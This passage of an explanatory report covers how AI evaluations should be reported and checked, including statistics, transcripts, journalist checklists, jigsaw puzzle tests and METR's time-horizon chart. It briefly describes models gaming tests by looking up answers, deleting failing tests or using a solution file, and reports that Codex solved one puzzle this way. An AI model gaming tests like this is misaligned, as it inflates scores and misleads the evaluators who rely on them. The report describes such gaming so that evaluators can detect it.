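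The distinction can affect whether one model counts as ahead of another. With ten trials per question, a second model with a score of 74% would almost certainly be better on these 100 questions, but it might be no better on similar ones. NIST found pairs like this when it analysed 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. It also tried a more elaborate statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question. That model gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy but depends on more assumptions about the data.

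### Registering the analysis in advance

Researchers who analyse their data in several ways can usually find one that gives an interesting result. If they try ten independent analyses and there is no real effect, the chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Registering the analysis plan in advance, often called *preregistration*, lets readers check whether the researchers published the analysis they had planned.

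The audit by Gringras and Salahshoor shows why evaluators should report whether they chose their analysis in advance. Their registered analysis found no clear difference between negative and positive papers in how far they were behind the frontier. But a simpler regression on the same data, which didn't adjust for the journal, put the negative papers 0.77 points closer to the frontier, with a 95% interval of 0.28 to 1.27. If they had chosen their analysis after seeing the results, they could have reported that negative papers test slightly newer models.

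Registration doesn't force anyone to follow the plan. Gringras and Salahshoor continued even though agreement between their human coders fell below their threshold, but readers can see this because the threshold was in the protocol. The international network describes a stricter procedure, in which evaluators write and approve the experiments and draft the report of the results before they start working with the model.

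### Publishing every trial

A complete set of trials shows how often a model fails, and the transcripts can show why. The Princeton researchers examined transcripts from a customer-service benchmark and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model, which the final accuracy scores didn't reveal. They also found errors in the benchmark's answer key, which had penalised agents for being confident when they were right.

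Transcripts can expose false successes too. A model may look up the answers online, delete a test it can't pass, or find a solution file left in the test environment. In each case, the score would rise without any improvement in the ability the evaluators wanted to measure.

If evaluators publish every transcript, future models may learn the questions and answers from them. Evaluators can instead release transcripts for a random sample of questions and keep the rest private until they retire the test. Readers can then check less, but a random sample is still less likely to mislead them than examples the evaluators picked.

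### Adding a current model, and running it again

Researchers who want to draw conclusions about "AI" from a study of a cheap model also need to test at least one current frontier model. They can limit the added cost by using a small sample. In the invented study, the team could have run Alder Max once on each of 50 cases chosen at random from the 200. If it had got 40 right, its Wilson interval would have been 67% to 89%, well above Alder Mini's 48% to 60%. A small sample can show that a failure doesn't apply to the frontier, though it can't distinguish between two similar models.

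To make up for the delay of peer review, researchers can run the same questions on a newer model once a journal accepts the paper. They should decide in advance how to choose that model, so that they can't try several and pick the most convenient, and they should publish the results for both models. If the questions have been online since the first version of the paper, the newer model may have been trained on them, so it helps to keep some questions unpublished.

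A trial with human participants is too slow to repeat this way, but researchers can rerun the part that involves only the model. Rodriguez and colleagues did this when they checked whether 2026 models gave the bad advice that had misled beginners in the laboratory trial.

### How often do evaluators report enough?

Ghosh and colleagues analysed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and found serious gaps:

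- Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that someone would need to repeat the test. These settings include the temperature and the maximum length of an answer.
- For tests of agents, none of the results included the evaluation plan or the limits on a run.
- When a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a model's results on the same benchmark (180 cases), the developers had provided none of the basic settings. The outsiders had provided 16.6% on average.
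- Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, so readers usually had nothing to compare a score with.

Some of these gaps may come from the way the software collects information. A setting that is missing from a leaderboard could still appear in a paper's appendix. The median benchmark had only three of the 28 expected documentation fields (10.7%), but the software had found a detailed description for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. No result had a link to a registered plan, but that doesn't prove that nobody registered one. The numbers are better evidence of what readers can easily find than of what evaluators have disclosed.

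The missing settings could greatly affect scores. Ghosh and colleagues found that scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%) where several organisations had results on the same metric. The 5% threshold doesn't allow for chance, so some of these differences may be random. The share was much lower, at 7.2%, among all pairs that more than one party had reported.

Very few academic papers report all their test settings, though the share is rising. In the *Frontier Lag* audit, 0.6% of papers from 2023 reported every setting that applied, compared with 3.0% of those from early 2026. Medicine has the most established reporting standards but doesn't clearly do better than other fields. Its papers were much more likely than coding papers to give the date of the test (28% against 5%), but slightly less likely to report every applicable setting (1.3% against 2.4%). Companies seem to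 be disclosing less than before. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 to 40 between the two most recent editions.

These figures describe reporting in general. VERSIO-AI, STREAM and the network's document are all recent and voluntary, so low disclosure doesn't show that they fail when people use them, though there is little evidence yet that they succeed. A good test would assign some papers to a checklist at random and measure how many of the results an independent team could repeat.

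### Cost and access

Most of these items take almost no effort to report. A team already knows the snapshot, the date, the prompt, the settings and the number of trials, so it only has to write them down. It can usually save every answer automatically. Human baselines, extra questions and frontier models are expensive, and some evaluators object that they can't afford to do everything. The international network acknowledges the problem but doesn't say which practices a team with few resources should put first. A team that can't afford the expensive items can still publish a useful result if it limits its conclusion to what it tested.

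Filling out forms also takes time, and Ghosh and colleagues argue that evaluators have rarely adopted documentation that makes them re-enter information. Evaluation Cards extracts existing information instead. It can't recover settings that nobody recorded, so it works best alongside testing software that logs them by default.

Lack of access is harder to solve. Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to provide researchers with access to commercial models and to make grants conditional on full reporting. The two proposals belong together because requiring frontier tests without paying for them would favour wealthy laboratories. Funding won't give researchers access to unreleased models or to settings that a company keeps secret. In those cases, evaluators can at least write "unknown", which is more informative than leaving the entry blank.

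### When the details are secret

Publishing a test for dangerous knowledge could help someone misuse that knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies leave the hazardous details out of their reports and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then adds a statement to the report. Readers have to trust that body, and a statement that it "reviewed" the evaluation would be of little use. The body should say what it saw, which claims it checked and what it disagreed with.

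Keeping questions private can also improve a test, because models can't learn them in training. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST programme that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. NIST is also working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on software for evaluations that protect both the developer's model and the data owner's questions. Such software could let outsiders test models, but evaluators would still need to publish the method, the number of trials and the uncertainty, which are rarely dangerous to reveal.

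### Can a complete report describe a bad test?

A team can complete a checklist and still have asked the wrong questions. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. VERSIO-AI can't detect what authors leave out, and the international network's document doesn't cover how to interpret results. If journals or regulators start to treat a full checklist as proof of quality, evaluators will have a reason to complete it without improving their work.

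Good reporting still makes weak tests easier to find. Jo's car wash studies gave the prompts, the number of trials and the results for each condition, so readers could see that "drive" was always the right answer. They could not have noticed this from just a headline about a prompt that fixes reasoning.

Evaluation Cards doesn't give grades or pass marks. This reduces the temptation to fill in fields just to score well, but it also puts less pressure on companies that disclose very little. Random checks would help more. A journal could pick one accepted paper in 20 and ask an independent team to repeat 50 trials using only the published description. If the team couldn't tell which model or prompt to use, the checklist would be incomplete, even if the authors had ticked every item.

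## What should journalists and policymakers check before relying on a claim?

Most people who pass on a claim about AI didn't run the test. A reporter may have an hour to decide whether to repeat it, and an official may have an afternoon before a meeting. They can still catch many errors if they start with the cheapest checks:

1. Find the original post, paper or launch page. Summaries often drop the model's name and the date.
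2. Confirm that it is authentic. A link to the conversation or a complete log is better than a screenshot.
3. Identify the snapshot and the configuration, including reasoning mode, tools and any human help.
4. Look for the number of trials, and whether the author reported all of them.
5. Repeat the test on a current model, with new questions as well as the original one.
6. Ask what result would have counted the other way. If every possible outcome would have fitted the headline, the test is no evidence for it.
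7. Word the conclusion no more widely than the test.

The sixth check costs nothing, and it works best if people do it before they repeat the test. How far they get with the others depends on how much time they have:

| Time | What to do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | Open the original, note the model and date, count the trials, and try the question once on a current model | Whether the headline matches the source |
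| A day | Run 20 to 30 new questions on a cheap and an expensive current model, and call the developer and an outside expert | Whether a very high or very low success rate still holds |
| Weeks, with a specialist body | Draw out a model's best performance, measure people on the same tasks, and test dangerous abilities or unreleased models | Whether a model's limits are clear enough to base a safety decision on |

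### Checking a story about jigsaw puzzles

The screenwriter John August (2026), in *Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles*, reported on 13 July that the best models were "shockingly bad" at something any child could do. He had tried several puzzles over a few days:

| Puzzle | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Photographed cardboard pieces | Codex 5.5 | Its first five matches were all wrong, and better photographs didn't fix the problem |
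| The same pieces | Claude Fable | A few correct matches among many impossible ones |
| A photographed 100-piece Snoopy puzzle | Claude Fable and Claude Opus 4.8 | They never finished the edge, even after August corrected mistakes by hand |
| A 36-piece digital puzzle | Codex 5.5 | Solved at the first attempt |
| A second digital puzzle | Codex 5.5 | Completed, but Codex had found the solution in the folder |
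| A digital bullseye | Codex 5.5 | Many mistakes, even with hints |

The first four checks can be done in ten minutes. The post is August's own account and includes photographs and the full text of several prompts. He has no obvious commercial interest in the result. He names the models and some of their effort settings but not the exact snapshots. "Codex (5.5 High)" presumably means GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's coding harness. He doesn't publish complete logs or say how many times he tried each puzzle.

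August changed the puzzle, the model and the instructions, so we can't tell from his results which change mattered. For example, he doesn't report asking Claude to solve any of the digital puzzles, so it may have been better at those than at photographs. Excluding the puzzle whose solution was in the folder, Codex solved one of two digital puzzles, which gives a Wilson interval of 9% to 91% for its success rate.

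He also had no human baseline. A child doing a 100-piece puzzle usually has the picture on the box and can pick up two pieces to see if they fit. The models had to work from images, which is a different task.

August acknowledges these limits. He writes that there was "no scientific method, no hypothesis" and invites readers to prove him wrong. He also reports the clean success, which counts against his title, and explains how Codex came to complete the second puzzle. A reporter could fairly write "AI agents failed most of a screenwriter's jigsaw tests in July but solved one 36-piece puzzle". His own results contradict the broader claim that "AI can't do jigsaw puzzles".

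### What larger jigsaw tests found

A reporter who looked for other evidence would have found *JigShape* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test from the same month. It used 250 digital puzzles of each size. For each puzzle, the model saw one image of all the numbered pieces, already the right way up, and had to work out where each piece belonged. On 16-piece puzzles, GPT-5.5 placed 70% of the pieces correctly and solved 26% of the puzzles completely. Claude Opus 4.8 placed only 8.5% of the pieces correctly, and random guessing would average 6.25%. On 64-piece puzzles, GPT-5.5's placement accuracy dropped to 4.4%.

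These results support August's general impression, but the paper's summary also goes too far in describing every model except GPT-5.5 as performing "at chance level" on the smallest puzzles. With 250 puzzles, the standard error for random guessing is only about 0.4 percentage points, so luck can't explain the 12% that Grok 4.2 scored with reasoning, or even Claude's 8.5%. Both models were useless as puzzle solvers, but they used some information from the pieces.

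A model's score also depends on how the task is defined. *Benchmark Results*, a developer's web page, reports that GPT-5.2, an older model, placed 77% of the pieces correctly on 16-piece puzzles. That is better than GPT-5.5 did in JigShape, but GPT-5.2 had a copy of the finished picture and could see its last three moves. Even with that help, it solved none of the 20 puzzles with 25 pieces. Readers would learn very little from a headline that gave either model's score without describing the task.

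August cites a 2025 study in which the best model restored pieces to their proper order 30% of the time, compared with more than 90% for people. He quotes the study fairly, but the JigShape paper adds that the study's best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 77% across all its tasks, which included multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also more than a year old by the time August wrote.

### Has anyone tried newer models?

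August's post had no update as of late August, and nobody seems to have published a retest of his puzzles on the models released in the autumn. A reporter who wants to use his story in December therefore needs to run a retest or say that the result dates from July.

A retest would take about a day. The reporter could cut 20 new photographs into 36 digital pieces each, give the files random names, and check that the folder contains no solutions. Before starting, they should decide what result would count against the story, such as a model solving at least half of the puzzles. They could also mix pieces from two pictures in a few extra folders to test whether the model detects the mismatch. If the model solved 18 of the 20 ordinary puzzles, the Wilson interval would be 70% to 97%, and the July story would clearly be out of date for puzzles like these. If it solved none, the interval would still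 extend up to 16%.

Results on other puzzles suggest that the retest is worthwhile. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 each failed all 200 puzzles in three sets: hard sudokus, mazes and a snowflake-shaped variant of sudoku. In October, the researchers tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which almost always solved hard snowflake puzzles in under a minute. These were different snowflake puzzles from the ones used in April, which could explain part of the change. But anyone who repeated the April result in October as a fact about current models would have badly misled their readers.

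### Guides written for reporters

Evaluation Cards, the software that collects published benchmark results, has a guide for reporters. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Journalists* describes a three-minute check for claims such as "Model X leads on benchmark Y". The reporter looks up the model and checks:

- whether the score comes from the developer or from someone else
- how much of the test's documentation is available
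- whether the scores in the comparison used the same questions, metric and units
- whether anyone has tested the relevant ability at all.

The guide also warns against treating a blank as a failure, since a blank means only that nobody reported a result. It recommends citing the dated version of the database instead of the company's launch page.

These checks work well for launch announcements but don't help with a blog post like August's, because the database covers only benchmark scores. They also can't confirm many results, because the developer's score is nearly always the only one published for that model and benchmark. The lack of a second score is worth telling readers about, but it isn't a sign that the developer's number is wrong.

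*Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) recommends that newsrooms write their own "fail tests" for the jobs they care about. In the article's own testing when GPT-5 came out, the model was slightly better than its predecessors at working out when, where and by whom a photograph was taken. The investigative group Bellingcat found it much worse than an older OpenAI model at working out where a photograph was taken. OpenAI had announced better "visual reasoning", but neither newsroom could have predicted its result from that phrase.

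CJR's *How to report better on artificial intelligence* advises reporters to ask whether a figure like "95 percent accuracy" comes from realistic cases or only from data the developer set aside for testing. It also suggests asking which mistakes the figure doesn't show. Two cancer tests with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they miss a tumour, which can be fatal, and how often they raise a false alarm, which leads to an unnecessary examination.

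### How the press misread METR's chart

The evaluation group METR publishes a widely shared chart of "time horizons". METR measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it finds this point by fitting a curve to the results of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The curve has roughly this form:

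P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete a task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the horizon were 12 hours and β were 1, a value made up for this example, the model would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks and 33% of 24-hour tasks.

Early social media posts about METR's paper left out the word "software". Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objected that the paper didn't claim its findings applied to tasks in general. A Sky News story from February 2026, carried by Coast FM as *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), overgeneralized in a similar way when it said that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The length of software tasks that models could complete was doubling, which isn't the same as AI becoming twice as good. The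 story does mention software before and after that sentence, but it explains only much lower down that the chart's measure allows a model to fail half the time.

One of the chart's main authors addressed common misreadings in a January post for METR (2026). The hours in a two-hour horizon measure human labour, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster. People can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than two hours, since some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more. The horizon also doesn't apply to other kinds of work. On tasks that involve using a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

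People also read too much into individual points on the chart. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Estimates for the same models have also changed. New tasks in January raised the figure for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

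The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make individual horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The same proportional increase in task length also doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A reporter can therefore say with some confidence that the software tasks models can handle are getting longer very quickly, but should be much more careful with a claim like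 "this model can do 12 hours of work".

METR responded by adding explanations to the chart's page and, from May, a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

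The first check is to find the original source of a claim. Newsroom America's article, which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original chart. METR puts the long-run trend at six to seven months, and a figure close to four months fits only the period since 2024. The journalist Derek Thompson took a safer approach by talking to METR's employees and reading their explanations before he listed the main misunderstandings of the chart.

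### Does the test support the claim?

Stanford HAI's guide gives policymakers three questions to ask: what exactly is the claim, what did the developer test, and do the two match? One of its examples is GPQA, a respected set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A company may use a high GPQA score to claim that its model has "graduate-level reasoning". The score is good evidence that the model can answer such questions, but whether it supports the wider claim depends on what else "reasoning" includes.

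The research paper behind the guide, *Measurement to Meaning*, divides the third question into five types of validity. The jigsaw tests and the articles about reporting provide an example of each:

| Type | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions cover the ability in the claim? | JigShape's pieces are already the right way up, so it leaves out part of solving a real puzzle |
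| Criterion | Does the score predict a result that people care about? | August now expects useful household robots later, but nobody has shown that jigsaw scores predict how well a robot loads a dishwasher |
| Construct | Does the score reflect the abstract ability and not something else? | A small model trained on JigShape placed 97% of pieces correctly, but only 10% once the pieces had straight edges, so it had hardly used the picture |
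| External | Does the result carry over to other settings? | Codex solved a digital puzzle but couldn't match photographed pieces |
| Consequential | What happens when people rely on the score? | Tests that give credit for lucky guesses encourage companies to build models that guess |

Officials can ask the same questions about a claim that a model is safe. Suppose a company says its model can't help anyone make a weapon and cites a low score on a written biology test. The official should ask whether the test covers the difficult steps, whether the model was refusing to answer, and whether scores on that test have predicted how people do in a laboratory. If the company can't answer, the score shows only how the model did on the test.

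### What the law already requires

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model do harmful things. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives the details. Companies that sign it agree to run evaluations that are rigorous enough to reproduce, and to try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. They must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless, for example, they can't find a qualified one.

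The Code is more useful to officials than to reporters, because companies send their full reports to the EU's AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only if that helps others assess or reduce the risk. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives the public somewhat more. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A reporter covering a launch can ask for that summary.

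These rules cover only severe risks, but consumer law can apply to everyday claims about usefulness. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

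### Should evidence have an expiry date?

It can be hard to tell when evidence about AI is out of date, so its date is worth checking. The programmer James had expected his text-adventure test to defeat models "for a good long while", but Claude Opus 5 solved it (*[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*). Specialists also misjudge the pace of progress. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and she called her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative".

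A claim that the best models can't do something should expire by default after about six months, or as soon as a clearly stronger model comes out. This is a rough figure based on Epoch AI's index, on which the frontier has recently risen 14 points a year. At that pace, it gains 8 points, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, about every seven months. Similarly, companies that sign the EU's Code agree to update their risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if something undermines their conclusions.

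The main objection to expiry dates is that companies could wait for unwelcome findings to lapse. To prevent this, expiry should trigger a new test without canceling the old result, which remains true of the model snapshot that researchers tested. Once a finding that models lack a dangerous ability expires, officials should treat the question as open. But if the finding was that models have the ability, officials should assume they still do until a new test shows otherwise, since newer models rarely lose abilities. Findings about safeguards should expire soonest, because a new jailbreak can make them worthless at any time.

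Retesting costs money, so not every finding is worth retesting. A date in the headline is enough for a light story about jigsaw puzzles. But if a hospital, school or regulator still relies on a result after six months, someone should pay to repeat the test.

### Time, expertise and permission

The checks that take ten minutes would have caught most of the misreadings of METR's chart, so they are worth doing even when reporters and officials don't have time for the rest. Wording a claim more narrowly takes no extra time. If there is no time to repeat a test, the story can give the model, the date and the number of trials so that readers can judge the result.

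Institutions sometimes go for years without checking a claim, and lack of time doesn't explain that either. CJR's older article describes a tool that the health software company Epic released in 2016 to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it without independent validation. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it in 2021, it worked much worse than Epic had advertised, and Epic stopped selling that version a year later.

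Journalists and policymakers can consult an expert in the field a claim concerns, and the right expert often works outside the AI industry. In the same article, the linguist Emily Bender recalls a story in which a company claimed that its tool would revolutionise mental health care. The people to ask were those who know how therapy works. Experts in a field can still misjudge AI, as the virologists did when they greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed in the laboratory. They are most useful for explaining what the work involves and whether a test covers it, but they are less reliable as a substitute for the test.

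Access is the hardest problem, even for specialists. A METR time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks, so METR can't cover every release. By August, it had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, but a model's absence from METR's chart isn't evidence of how capable it is.

Independent testers also depend on the companies they test. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR reports that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. That may well be a good reason, but readers can't check METR's conclusions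 against the removed evidence.

METR had negotiated the right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Reporters should look for a similar statement in any "independent" assessment, and ask who chose the tests, who paid for them and who could block publication. Governments that rely on such assessments can go further by requiring developers to give evaluators access and the right to disclose what the developer removed.
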